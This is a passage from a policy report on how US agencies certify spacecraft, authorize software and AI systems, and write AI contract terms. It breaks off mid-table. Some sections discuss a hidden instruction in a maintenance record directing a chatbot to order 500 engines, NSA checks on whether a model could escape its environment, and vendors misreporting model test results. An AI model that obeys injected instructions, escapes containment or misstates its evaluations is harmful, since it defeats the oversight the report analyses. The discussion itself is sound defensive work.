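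NASA had a strong reason to want Starliner. *Next Crewed Boeing Starliner Flight Not Until 2028* (Smith, 2026) reports that the price of NASA's seats on Russian capsules had eventually reached $90 million each. NASA also wanted two American suppliers so that it could keep flying if one had to stop.

A buyer that wants two suppliers can find it hard to reject the weaker one. Boeing had agreed to a fixed price, so it had to absorb most of the extra cost, which passed $2 billion in 2025. If NASA had kept refusing to fly Starliner, Boeing might have left the program, and NASA would have needed years to develop a replacement. Witnesses told investigators that many people believed the program's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched. NASA conceded that it had let its goal of having two suppliers influence engineering and operational decisions, especially during and just after the mission.

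NASA could leave Starliner's crew on the station in 2024 only because SpaceX had a capsule to bring them home. Having two working suppliers makes it easier to reject an unsafe vehicle. But the pressure to accept an unsafe vehicle is strongest while the buyer is still trying to get its second supplier into service.

### Why did SpaceX succeed under the same program?

Zimmerman, who runs a space blog and favors private enterprise, blames Boeing for the failure. He argues that if NASA's light management had caused it, SpaceX should have had similar trouble, but SpaceX had the same freedom and built a capsule that works. He thinks NASA should buy from better companies, and he opposes the closer supervision that the investigators recommend.

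The comparison does show that light management alone was not enough to cause the failure. Both companies missed their original target of 2017, but SpaceX began carrying astronauts in 2020. It had experience with a similar spacecraft, having flown cargo to the station in an earlier Dragon since 2012. It also had the advantage of building its own thrusters, while Boeing relied on a subcontractor. And it fixed the cause of Crew Dragon's 2019 explosion before it flew a crew, while Boeing and NASA never fully explained the thruster failures on Starliner's first two flights.

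With only two companies to compare, nobody can say how much each of these differences mattered. SpaceX's record is also too short to show that NASA's supervision was adequate. By September 2026 SpaceX had launched 13 crews for NASA and lost none. A capsule with a 1-in-20 chance of killing its crew on each flight would still have about an even chance of flying 13 crews without losing one (0.95^13 ≈ 0.51).

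Zimmerman's remedy also requires NASA to recognize the better company before it buys. In 2014 NASA promised Boeing $1.6 billion more than SpaceX, and it learned which capsule was less reliable only after years of development and flight. Under light supervision, safety depends mostly on the quality of the supplier's own engineering, and the buyer has less information to judge it. When a reporter asked about supervision of SpaceX, Isaacman answered that NASA should take the same care with every contractor, whatever its past success.

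### Starliner in late 2026

NASA has begun to supervise Boeing more closely. Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* reported the changes, which a member of the safety panel described in June 2026. The program has clarified who is responsible for what during missions, and Boeing's mission managers now work directly with NASA's. A new review team must ensure there is a complete plan for qualifying the propulsion system before Starliner flies again. Isaacman also wants to rebuild NASA's engineering staff, which he thinks relies too much on contractors. These steps give NASA more knowledge and an earlier chance to object, though it is too soon to tell whether managers will listen.

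In a mid-2026 audit, NASA's inspector general blamed overconfidence, unrealistic schedules and NASA's limited knowledge of Starliner, according to the Russian news site Lenta.ru (*Отчет о Starliner указал на проблемы Boeing*, 2026). This supports the earlier investigators' account. The auditors also found that NASA did not know when it would certify the spacecraft (Howell, *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope*, 2026).

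The next flight, Starliner-1, will carry only cargo. As of late October, NASA and Boeing planned to launch it in January 2027. They are aiming to launch Starliner-2, a regular mission with four people aboard, in mid-2028. Isaacman has promised not to fly another crew until the propulsion system is fully qualified. In the meantime, NASA has arranged to buy up to six more Crew Dragon missions.

NASA may now need Boeing more than it did in 2024. SpaceX intends to retire Crew Dragon within a few years, possibly before the station closes. Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule* (2026) reports that NASA will pay another $359 million to upgrade Starliner and certify a new rocket to launch it. Boeing still has a fixed-price contract, but NASA is paying for part of the recovery. The Space Review notes that Isaacman defends Starliner by citing the value of having two suppliers,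 the same goal that the investigators linked to excessive risk.

Boeing has added heat barriers, parts that carry heat away from the thrusters, and software that fires the thrusters less often. In ground tests, these changes lowered thruster temperatures by about 100°F. According to Xinhua's *NASA, Boeing outline next steps for Starliner* (2026), Starliner-1 will test the changes in space, but Boeing will finish the redesigned thruster valve, new crew module thrusters, and small parachute changes only after that flight. Unless NASA adds another test flight, these later parts will first fly together on Starliner with four people aboard. NASA will have to qualify them through ground tests, and inadequate ground qualification was one of the main failures before the 2024 flight.

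## What does the Pentagon approve when it accredits software?

When the Pentagon accredits software, it mainly checks whether an attacker could steal or corrupt the data or shut the system down, whereas NASA certifies that a spacecraft can carry people on a particular mission. If a senior official finds the remaining risk acceptable, they sign an authorization to operate (ATO), which every Pentagon system needs before it goes into use.

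The procedure that leads to this signature is the Risk Management Framework. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote it to help agencies comply with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, which makes each agency responsible for protecting its information systems. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a study for CSET, explains that officials approve a combination of people, procedures and software for one mission, rather than a piece of technology in isolation, much as NASA certifies a capsule together with its rocket and ground systems.

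### Six steps to a signature

Suppose an Army supply unit wants a chatbot that reads maintenance records and drafts orders for spare parts. Under the Department of Defense's *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022), the Army first names the responsible people, decides how much risk it will tolerate and defines the system's boundary. The process then has six more steps.

The unit first categorizes the system by how much harm would follow if outsiders read the data, somebody altered it, or the system stopped working. Specialists call these losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Integrity mostly refers to tampering, so a chatbot misreading a genuine record would hardly count as a loss of integrity.

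Choosing a system's Impact Level takes judgment. Oliverio (2026) explains in *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* that the Pentagon's Impact Levels 4 and 5 both cover controlled unclassified information, which still needs specific safeguards. Level 5 has stricter requirements and applies if the system counts as a national security system. Some guidance lets a commander decide whether it does, and commanders tend to consider their own systems important.

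The unit then selects controls, which are the safeguards it will put in place. NIST's catalog contains more than 1,000, and several hundred apply to most military systems. For the chatbot, one control might restrict who can log in and another might require a record of every query. NIST expects each organization to tailor the list to its mission.

To implement the controls, engineers install tools such as firewalls and encryption, and the unit writes rules for its staff. They upload evidence of these measures to a repository. They can avoid much of this work by building the chatbot on a platform the government has already approved, because an application designed for such a platform can inherit more than 80% of its controls from it.

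An assessor then checks whether the controls work as intended. The unit fixes what it can and lists the remaining weaknesses in a "plan of action and milestones", with a remedy for each. Carroll found that assessments range in depth from a physical audit of the system to a review on paper to a phone call.

In the fifth step, the authorizing official can approve the system, approve it with conditions, allow tests only, or refuse. The complete package contains the security plan, the assessment report, the plans for fixing known weaknesses and the signed decision. Like NASA's certification package, it keeps the known shortcomings on file with the approval.

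Contractors can carry out the assessment, but only a government official can accept the risk. That official is often a general or a senior civilian, who may have a handful of staff and be responsible for hundreds of systems. The Pentagon keeps these officials separate from the managers who buy software so that cost and schedule do not override security. NASA's technical authorities are similarly independent.

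The last step, monitoring, continues for as long as the system runs. An ATO usually lasts three years, according to Carnegie Mellon University (2023), assuming no major change affects the system's security. An official may grant only one year if the program's funding is guaranteed for only that long. Continuous monitoring has been a formal requirement since 2014, but Carroll found that officials rarely achieve it and often return to a system only when its ATO is about to expire. Significant changes are supposed to trigger a new review, though nobody has defined "significant" precisely. A vendor could replace the model behind the supply unit's chatbot several times in three years, and the unit would have to judge each time whether the change was significant.

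### Why a second office may refuse an ATO

Reciprocity is an agreement between offices to accept each other's security assessments. It should spare a program from repeating work, but a second official can still say no.

Carroll illustrates the difficulty with a hypothetical program manager who wants Air Force, Army and Navy units to use the same AI-enabled drones. An Air Force official approves the system. An Army official agrees to read the package but struggles with its format, cares about different controls and prefers another way of assessing them, so the Army unit gets no authorization to operate (ATO). The manager could ask the Pentagon's chief information officer to settle the dispute, but soldiers need the drones, so the manager builds a new package instead. Because the drones also use raw intelligence data, the intelligence agencies must issue their own ATO.

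The Department of the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen authorizing officials, with different forms and requirements. They cannot search each other's repositories, so a program's staff may never learn that someone has already assessed the same product. Officials also gain little by relying on a colleague's work, because they are responsible for any breach themselves.

In the Department of Defense's *Resolving Risk Management Framework and Cybersecurity Reciprocity Issues* (2024), the deputy secretary told senior leaders to collaborate on testing and reciprocity. A playbook from the same year directs officials to escalate disputes. Carroll concludes that programs still often give up and start again.

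Some refusals are reasonable, because the second unit may want to use the software differently. A package written for a chatbot that drafts orders may be of little help to an official judging a chatbot that places them.

Carroll wants the Pentagon to go further and presume that any valid ATO is good enough for other units, except for high-risk systems such as nuclear command. This would remove a lot of duplicate work. It could also worsen what Carroll calls "authorizing official shopping", in which programs look for the official who demands the least, because they would gain much more from a lenient official whose approval applied across the military. To counter this, Carroll proposes publishing a minimum set of critical controls and testing systems continuously, which would at least limit how lenient an official could be.

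### How long approval takes

Nobody knows how long an ATO takes on average. Carroll searched public and internal government records and found no baseline for the whole process or for any step. People also measure from different starting points. A program manager may count from when the contract is awarded, and an authorizing official from when a complete package arrives, so both can honestly give figures that differ by a year.

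The study's best figure comes from a cybersecurity firm that reviewed 20 of its own federal projects and found that approval took up to 36 months. More than half of the projects lost time waiting for logins or access to the right portal, and unclear or inaccessible expectations was cited as one cause of delay in every project that took over a year. Twenty projects from one firm cannot show what is typical, and the maximum gives little indication of how long most approvals took. But the causes are plausible, since they match what program managers and officials told Carroll.

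The study gives no total cost in dollars, but it reports that compliance work consumes part of a program's budget, while the official who demands the work has no budget to protect. Delay can also make systems less secure. An Amazon Web Services employee told Carroll that the company can be slow to offer the government its more secure designs because each version needs approval. A former intelligence officer blamed civilian deaths on software whose fixes "were sitting on the shelf" awaiting an ATO. The study gives no details that would let a reader check this claim.

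For a new vendor, much of the delay comes before anyone examines the software. The vendor has to find an available official with the right authority, and there is no central directory of these officials. At least one program at the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, faced a backlog of more than a year. Carroll compares the next step to "taking an exam without a syllabus", because the vendor must find out which controls that official cares about.

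Carroll gives two reasons why a decade of reforms did not solve the problem. First, most of the reforms sped up the later steps, which helps programs that already have an ATO, but a newcomer probably loses more time in the early steps. (This estimate relies on practitioners' experience and is only illustrative.) Second, most of the reforms did not change officials' incentives. Officials may be blamed if attackers break into a system they approved, but they risk nothing by asking for another document.

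Congress has begun to change those incentives. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 orders the Pentagon to set deadlines for ATO decisions, create a way to appeal delays, justify delays in writing and report to Congress twice a year. Carroll considers it the only reform that directly changes who is accountable for a delay, though it is too early to tell whether officials will behave differently.

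### Which reforms work

Continuous authorization has the longest record. Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, began using it in 2018. The official approves the pipeline developers use to write, scan and release software, so they can publish an update without asking for a new ATO. In 2024 the Pentagon set criteria that apply to all its components and include continuous monitoring and active cyber defense. The method makes updates much faster, but a program needs an initial ATO first. Most stories of an "ATO in a day" come from programs that had already built such a pipeline.

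It could suit AI services, whose vendors update them often, but the automated checks would have to include tests of the model. A scan for known software flaws could pass a new version that follows twice as many hidden instructions as the old one.

Katie Arrington, then the Pentagon's acting chief information officer, launched the newer Software Fast Track in spring 2025. Vendors were to submit a list of their software's components and an outside security assessment, which AI tools would then review. It is unclear how much faster this has made approvals. The program also relies on outside assessors, while the Pentagon has become less willing to require them elsewhere. In July 2026 it halted planned third-party certifications under CMMC, its cybersecurity program for contractors, as Wakeman (2026) reported in *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’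 review*.

Arrington said in 2025 that she was "blowing up the RMF". That September, the Pentagon announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, whose ten principles include automation, reciprocity and a focus on critical controls. The construct maps onto the steps of the RMF, which Carroll still described as the governing framework in August 2026. It addresses more of the known problems than any earlier reform. Carroll could not yet judge its results, but expects it to help cloud applications more than unusual products such as drones.

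The Army's Project Gatekeeper went live on 23 October 2026. Before bidding for a contract, vendors can upload code to an Army platform, which tests it in isolation against the Army's standards and reports within minutes what needs fixing. Mitchell (2026), in *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*, reported that for now vendors need a Pentagon access card, which many newcomers do not have. The Army plans to allow access through an ordinary government login. It also plans to use frontier AI models to strengthen the security tools and rank the problems those tools find, but it had not named the models.

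So continuous authorization works for programs already inside the system, Gatekeeper has opened to some vendors, and most of the construct's benefits are still only promised. The Pentagon also keeps adding rules. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software", which sets those procedures, took effect on 8 September 2026.

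### FedRAMP, the civilian equivalent for cloud services

Civilian agencies issue ATOs under the same law. For unclassified cloud services, they rely on the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which the General Services Administration runs. FedRAMP assesses a service once against a common standard and stores the results where other agencies can use them. Congress wrote the program into law in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2023. The act tells agencies to presume an existing assessment is adequate, but each agency still signs its own ATO.

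A vendor traditionally needed an agency to sponsor its FedRAMP application, and agencies told GAO that they avoided sponsoring vendors because of the cost, which could include hiring staff. Without a sponsor, many companies with secure products could not get authorized.

A redesign called FedRAMP 20x replaces much of the paperwork with data that computers can check automatically, and uses AI to help with assessments. FedRAMP considers hiring and keeping enough staff its greatest risk. In August 2025, FedRAMP also began moving AI chatbots for everyday federal work to the front of the 20x queue. To qualify, a vendor had to offer features that large organizations need, such as single sign-on, and guarantee to keep each customer's data separate. These conditions concern administration and data protection, so a chatbot could meet them all and still give poor answers.

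### How ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil

OpenAI announced on 9 February 2026 that it would bring ChatGPT to the Pentagon's portal. In June one of its officials expected a launch in early July, but the Pentagon opened the service, ChatGPT Mil, on 31 August. The process took less than seven months from the announcement, which is quick compared with the longest projects in Carroll's study. OpenAI had advantages that a small vendor lacks, since it already had a Pentagon agreement and the portal already existed.

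The Pentagon could not give its staff accounts on the public service because they would be entering controlled unclassified information, so engineers built a separate environment. In *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), OpenAI promised that the data would stay inside the government environment and that it would not train its public or commercial models on it.

A former defense official who had taken part in such tests told Tucker they were "arduous". The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs many of the Pentagon's networks, finds the computing power, keeps track of users and their security conditions, and anticipates what they may ask for. The National Security Agency (NSA) looks for ways an attacker could get into the environment or the model could get out. The official was describing how the Pentagon prepares frontier models in general, so the tests of ChatGPT may have differed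 in detail.

The Pentagon has not published the authorization package. The table shows what its officials and OpenAI have made public.

| Question | What is public about ChatGPT Mil |
|---|---|
| Can it hold sensitive unclassified data? | Yes, with accreditation at Impact Level 5 |
| Is it separate from the commercial service? | Yes |
| Can attackers get in? | The NSA looks for ways; no published results |
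| Can the model get out? | The NSA looks for ways; no published results |
| How often are its answers wrong? | No published test |
| Does it obey instructions hidden in documents? | No published test |
| Does it refuse harmful requests? | OpenAI mentions safeguards; no published test |
| Who retests it when OpenAI changes the model? | No published rule |

OpenAI may well have run tests on the last four questions for its commercial models, and the Pentagon may have run some in private, but a user can't learn the results from the accreditation. In its launch announcement, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon) mentioned the Impact Level but not how the model behaves.

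OpenAI wrote that its safeguards support "all lawful uses", a phrase close to the one at the center of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Vincent reports that the dispute derailed a plan to put Anthropic's Claude on the portal. The two sides disagreed about what the Pentagon could do with the model, which is a separate matter from whether the model's environment is secure.

The approval is unusually broad. An ATO is supposed to fit a particular mission, but the Pentagon offers ChatGPT Mil for planning, policy, logistics and administration. An assessor can check once that all of the portal's users log in securely, but nobody can examine every use in advance. The harm from a wrong answer depends on whether the user is filling in a travel form or reconciling a helicopter's maintenance records. Pentagon and OpenAI officials told Tucker that they do not want people to use the portal's models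 for combat, which rules out some of the worst cases.

The Pentagon also plans to add features over time to the service, which started with chat, files, projects and custom versions of ChatGPT. If a new feature lets the model act on other systems, the risk will be quite different from that of a chatbot that only writes text.

### Does any control concern how the model behaves?

A few controls in NIST's catalog come close. One of them, "information output filtering", requires an organization to check that a program's output matches what it expects. NIST had in mind attacks such as database injection, in which strange output can reveal that somebody has tricked the program. The control isn't in NIST's standard baselines. An authorizing official could select it for a chatbot, but someone would then have to define the expected output of a system that can write almost anything.

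Other controls limit the damage from bad behavior. For example, somebody might hide an instruction in a maintenance record telling the supply unit's chatbot to order 500 engines. If the access controls let the chatbot draft orders but not submit them, a clerk has a chance to notice. NASA also requires a way to contain failures of critical software. The NSA's search for ways a model might escape tests this kind of control too, by checking whether the environment would hold the model whatever it tried to do.

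Containment does not help when the model does its permitted job badly. The chatbot has to read the records and write summaries. If it leaves a cracked rotor out of a summary, it has broken no access rule and nobody has tampered with the data.

Control assessors are also poorly equipped to evaluate an AI model. Carroll writes that evaluating an AI system's training data or decisions takes completely different skills from completing a package for the framework. Assessors already ask for irrelevant hardware documents when they review cloud software. For an AI model, some of the usual evidence is meaningless or impossible to produce, and engineers can spend weeks explaining why.

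Carroll proposes that programs meet a set of critical controls and then let AI agents attack the system continuously, instead of completing the rest of the checklist. These tests could expose some bad behavior that attackers exploit, such as obedience to hidden instructions, but would be less likely to catch ordinary mistakes. Carroll also warns that people may trust the agents' findings too readily, and that a collection of every system's weaknesses would be valuable to an enemy.

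The framework leaves tests of whether software does its job to a separate instruction, DoDI 5000.89. The Pentagon also has a December 2024 manual, DoDM 5000.101, on operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It applies to programs that the Pentagon's director of operational testing oversees, which are mostly weapons and other large systems, so a chatbot subscription may well fall outside it. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office offers an optional Responsible AI Toolkit, with a version for generative AI, that helps teams identify risks and plan tests. The announcements of ChatGPT Mil mentioned neither the manual nor the toolkit.

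Binding rules may come from Congress. The defense act for fiscal 2026 orders the Pentagon to form a team to develop a common framework for assessing AI models by mid-2027. Meanwhile, the Pentagon's leaders are pushing for speed. Secretary Pete Hegseth said in 2026 that barriers to testing and authorizations to operate (ATOs) were now "operational risks", which could mean better-staffed test offices or fewer tests.

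Until then, an office that wants evidence about behavior can require it in the contract. The Department of Defense already requires its organizations to write specific security requirements into their contracts, and they could add a test of hidden instructions. But they often neglect even the security requirements. Carroll cites a 2021 GAO review in which three of five weapons programs had awarded contracts without specifying the cybersecurity process. Some relied on phrases such as "comply with the RMF", and contractors told GAO that they could not tell from these what the government wanted.

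## Do contractors keep security promises that nobody checks?

Contractors hold a lot of sensitive military information on their own networks, where no official signs an authorization to operate. For years the Pentagon mostly took their word that they protected this information. When auditors checked, many contractors had not done what they promised. These findings are the best available evidence on safety terms that rely on attestation, because the Pentagon has used such terms for about a decade and comparable terms for AI are new.

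### A score that contractors give themselves

The promise comes from a contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, in the Pentagon's supplement to the federal purchasing rules. Since the end of 2017, contractors who handle controlled unclassified information have had to meet the 110 security requirements in a standard called NIST SP 800-171. They must also report cyber incidents within 72 hours and include the same clause in subcontracts that involve the information.

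Suppose a machine shop makes brackets for a fighter jet from controlled drawings. To score itself, the shop starts with 110 points and subtracts one, three or five for each requirement it has not met, depending on how serious the gap is. It loses five points if its staff log in with only a password. A shop that met none of the requirements would score −203. The shop enters its total in a Pentagon database and writes a plan for closing the gaps. The Pentagon wanted a score on file but set no general minimum, so a shop with a poor score could still win work.

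### What auditors found

In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the nine contractors it reviewed were not meeting many of the requirements. Some failures were basic, such as weak passwords. The inspector general also blamed the Pentagon, which had sent out documents without proper security markings and not verified that contractors' networks were secure.

The Pentagon then began to grade its confidence in each score (Schoemaker, 2024, *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*). A self-assessment earns low confidence. Confidence is medium if officials review the security plan and interview the contractor, and high only after they check the site.

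A 2022 Pentagon report on audits of 117 suppliers identified hundreds of unmet requirements, an average of between two and nine per supplier out of 110. The gaps may be less serious than the total suggests, but one can be enough for an attacker, and these suppliers had been obliged to meet the requirements for more than four years.

In a survey of 300 defense suppliers the same year, 70% claimed to comply based on self-assessments, but only 13% met the minimum requirements. A survey is weaker evidence than an audit because it relies on the suppliers' own answers, though they had no obvious reason to exaggerate their failures.

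Self-assessment scores reached a record high in 2026, yet contractors still doubted that their own scores were accurate, according to *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026). *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) described similar results from surveys by Kiteworks and CyberSheath. Both companies sell compliance products or services, so they have a commercial interest in finding a problem.

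These results don't give a reliable rate of false scores for the whole industry, because nine contractors are too few and the result for the 117 depends on how the Pentagon chose them. Some wrong scores were probably honest mistakes. A shop that receives unmarked drawings may not know which of its computers the standard covers.

### The attempt to add outside checks

In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2020, Congress ordered the Pentagon to develop a consistent cybersecurity framework for its contractors. The result was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which requires contractors to reach a certain level of security to win a contract. It mostly checks whether contractors meet requirements they already had.

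| Level | Information it protects | Requirements | Planned check | Check in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary contract information | 15 | Self-assessment every year | Unchanged |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | Outside assessor every three years for most contractors | Self-assessment every three years |
| 3 | The same, against the most capable attackers | 134 | Government assessors every three years | Suspended |

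Someone at the company must also affirm each year that it still complies. At Level 2, a contractor can start with a few gaps but must close them within 180 days.

The first version of the program would have sent outside assessors to 221,286 companies. Contractors and some government agencies objected to the burden. Frank Kendall, who later became Secretary of the Air Force, objected that private assessors would decide who could bid for government work, which he considered the government's job. After about 850 public comments, the Pentagon suspended its pilot and started a new round of rulemaking. The revised plan cut the number of companies needing an outside assessment by about 65%, to 78,085.

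The Pentagon estimates that a Level 2 self-assessment would cost a company about $14,300 a year and an outside assessment about $37,000. Across roughly 80,000 companies, the difference is $1.8 billion a year. These figures leave out the cost of the security measures themselves.

The final contract rule came out in September 2025, and self-assessments under it began on 10 November. Outside assessments were to follow a year later, but Host (2026), in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, reported that there were around 100 assessors and that experts thought the program needed thousands. If 78,085 companies each need an assessment every three years, 100 assessors would have to complete about 260 a year each, or roughly one every working day. In its review of the rollout, GAO had found that the Pentagon had not systematically assessed the outside factors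 that could upset its plans.

On 13 July 2026, the Pentagon suspended the outside assessments four months before they were due to start. It called the program "structurally incompatible" with its need to expand the defense industry quickly, according to Faegre Drinker's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Third-Party Audit Requirements* (2026). *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* (Stone, 2026) reported that industry executives had warned that the rule was driving small suppliers out of military work. The Pentagon also told its contracting officers to remove the outside assessments from solicitations and existing contracts. The older clause still applies, so contractors' obligations have not changed, but fewer people will check whether they meet them.

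The Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments. Over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026), though many of these respondents would save money from it. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a security company's summary of reporting by Federal News Network, covers 997 of the responses. Respondents often complained about the cost of software licenses, specialized systems and documentation, and some mentioned assessors' fees. Apart from the fees, much of this is the cost of meeting a standard that many of them had already agreed to meet. The complaints suggest that many contractors had put off the spending until somebody was about to check, but they do not prove that anyone gave a false score, because a contractor that complied all along would also pay for licenses.

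Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon official, had promised to scrap the Risk Management Framework, but in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), she argued that this was the wrong time to loosen the standard.

By the end of October, a Pentagon task force had outlined several possible changes, but the Pentagon had approved none of them. The options include clearer guidance for assessors, better marking of sensitive documents, credit for work done under other security frameworks, and a narrower restart of the outside assessments. Most contractors still assess themselves, nearly seven years after Congress asked for the framework.

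### Would outside checks be easier for AI?

In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys and to apply it to contractors through their contracts. The framework is supposed to extend existing ones, including CMMC, and it covers threats such as stolen model weights, poisoned training data and disloyal employees. Like an authorization to operate, it deals mainly with security, not with how the model behaves.

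The Pentagon has suspended CMMC's outside checks, so if the AI framework copies the current version, developers will mostly assess their own security.

The shortage of assessors should be less of a problem for frontier AI, because CMMC has to cover tens of thousands of companies, while only a handful of developers make the most capable models. Schoemaker points out that outside assessment has worked better for cloud services under FedRAMP, where assessors examine one product instead of a company's whole network, and expects AI to resemble the cloud in this respect. AI does seem likely to need fewer assessments, but each one would be harder, because few people can evaluate a frontier model and the developer may replace it within months.

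### When a false promise becomes expensive

Without outside checks, the Pentagon's main legal tool against false scores is the False Claims Act, which Congress passed during the Civil War to punish dishonest army suppliers. A company that knowingly makes a false statement to get federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a company can't avoid liability by refusing to check. The statement must also be material, which roughly means it could affect the government's decision to pay. A whistleblower can bring the case on the government's behalf and usually receives 15% to 30% of the money recovered.

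MORSECORP, a defense contractor in Massachusetts, gave itself a security score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its actual score was −142, but it did not correct the score in the database until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. In 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million.

In the same year, Raytheon and Nightwing, which had bought part of Raytheon's cybersecurity business, agreed to pay $8.4 million. The government alleged that Raytheon had used a network without the required protections for work on 29 defense contracts and subcontracts, and had never written a proper security plan for it.

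Georgia Tech's research corporation settled for $875,000, also in 2025. The government alleged that the university had reported a score of 98 for a "fictitious" computing environment that did not match any system it used for the covered work. It also alleged that one university lab had gone without antivirus software for years. The settlement did not establish liability.

In each of these cases, it was enough for the government to allege that the contractor had been paid after misstating its security. The government did not need to show that an attacker had stolen anything. All three cases began with whistleblowers, so they reveal little about how many false scores went unnoticed. The sums are small for a large company. Raytheon's parent has annual sales of around $80 billion, and $8.4 million is about 0.01% of that.

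### What would a provably false statement about a model look like?

A network either has antivirus software or it doesn't. A model's behavior varies from one conversation to the next, so it is harder to show that a vendor's statement about it is false. The benefits agency from the first section, which wants an assistant that ignores instructions hidden in claim files, might receive any of these statements from a vendor:

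| Vendor's statement | What could prove it false |
|---|---|
| "The assistant is safe and aligned." | Probably nothing, unless the contract defines the words |
| "The assistant obeys at most 0.5% of hidden instructions." | A large enough test on similar files |
| "Our assistant obeyed 4 of 1,000 hidden instructions in our May test." | The test logs |
| "You are receiving the version we tested." | The vendor's release records |

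The last two are the easiest to enforce because they describe past or present facts that the vendor has on record. They also resemble the existing cases. A vendor that tests one version and delivers another has done roughly what the government accused Georgia Tech of doing. A vendor that learns from a later test that its assistant obeys 40 instructions, but keeps showing the agency the old result, is in much the same position as MORSECORP.

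Testing the claim of a 0.5% rate requires statistics. If the claim is true, the assistant will obey an average of five hidden instructions in a test of 1,000. It will still obey eight or more in about 13% of such tests, so eight failures would be only weak evidence against the claim. It will obey twelve or more in only about one test in 180, so twelve failures would be strong evidence that the rate for those files is above 0.5%. The vendor could still reply that the agency's files were harder than its own. Even if the agency rebutted that, it would have to show that the vendor knew the claim was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The most important evidence would be the vendor's internal test results, which the agency may never see unless an employee comes forward or the contract gives it access.

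A vendor that breaks a promise about future behavior has usually breached its contract but not committed fraud, unless it never meant to keep the promise. Regular signed statements help because each one describes the model's current state. If a vendor promises in January to stay below the limit and then signs a statement each month that it has done so, it can be caught making a false statement in any month.

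An agency can also settle in advance whether a term is material. According to Tillipman, the Energy Department has done this for a clause based on the Trump administration's "Unbiased AI Principles" by treating compliance as material to whether a company can win a contract and get paid. That removes one possible defense, but a court would still need a way to decide whether a particular model was biased.

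The law also gives vendors a reason to say as little as possible. A vendor that runs no tests and calls its assistant "industry-leading" has said nothing that anyone could prove false. To get a claim it can check, the agency has to name the test, the version and the limit in the contract, and require the vendor to report the result.

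## What do US civilian contracts now require of AI models?

Since 19 October 2026, contracting officers at GSA, the government's central purchasing agency, have had to include an AI clause (GSAR 552.239-7001) in new contracts for chatbots and similar products. Most of the clause protects the government's data. A few terms concern how the model behaves, but none sets a score the model must reach.

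### The White House rules behind the clause

OMB, the White House budget office, issued two memos on AI in April 2025. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI and requires an impact assessment for "high-impact" uses, in which the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that seriously affects someone's rights or safety. Using an assistant to help caseworkers decide benefit claims could count as high-impact. M-25-22 covers how agencies buy AI. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the first draft of the clause, required vendors to give agencies the information they need for the M-25-21 impact assessment, and took its definition of "American AI systems" from M-25-22.

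An executive order of July 2025 added a political requirement. Agencies may buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The models must answer factual questions truthfully and must be ideologically neutral. OMB told agencies in December 2025 how to apply these principles. Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025) lists what vendors must provide, including a model card summarizing the model's training process, known risks and benchmark scores, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. A vendor can meet a requirement to disclose benchmark scores even if its model scores poorly.

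The Energy Department went further by tying payment to these principles. Its clause, mentioned in the previous section, therefore imposes a severe penalty for failing to meet a vague standard. GSA started from the same principles but ended up with much weaker wording.

### From the March draft to the October clause

GSA published the first draft of its AI clause on 6 March 2026. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) noted that this was soon after the Pentagon's public break with Anthropic. GSA had hoped to add the clause to its schedules within weeks. After contractors objected, it postponed the clause and took comments until 3 April, according to GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). GSA published a second draft on 17 June and took comments until 3 August.

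GSA issued the final text in late September as a class deviation, which let it use the new contract language without first making a formal rule. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), a memo by GSA's senior procurement executive, sets out the procedure. A deviation stays in force until GSA rescinds it or writes it into its regulations. Contracting officers may add new language to an existing contract only if the vendor gets something in return ("appropriate consideration"). Many agencies will therefore keep using AI for a while under contracts that lack the clause.

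GSA's March draft was the most aggressive of the three versions. It gave the government a license to use the AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's discretionary policies. It did not require the vendor to retrain the model, so the ban would have been easier to apply to usage policies and the filters around a model than to refusals learned in training. Yet the draft also required vendors to warn the government when they weakened a model's guardrails, so GSA was treating guardrails as both an obstacle and a protection.

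GSA probably dropped or softened the ban on refusals. The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed a narrower license in the June draft. PolicyRisk's *GSA Seeks Input on AI Data Protection Regulations* (2026) lists nine provisions of that draft, and a ban on refusals is not among them. Will's detailed account of the final clause, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026), does not include one either, though both summaries may have left it out.

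| Term | Draft of 6 March | Draft of 17 June | In force from 19 October |
|---|---|---|---|
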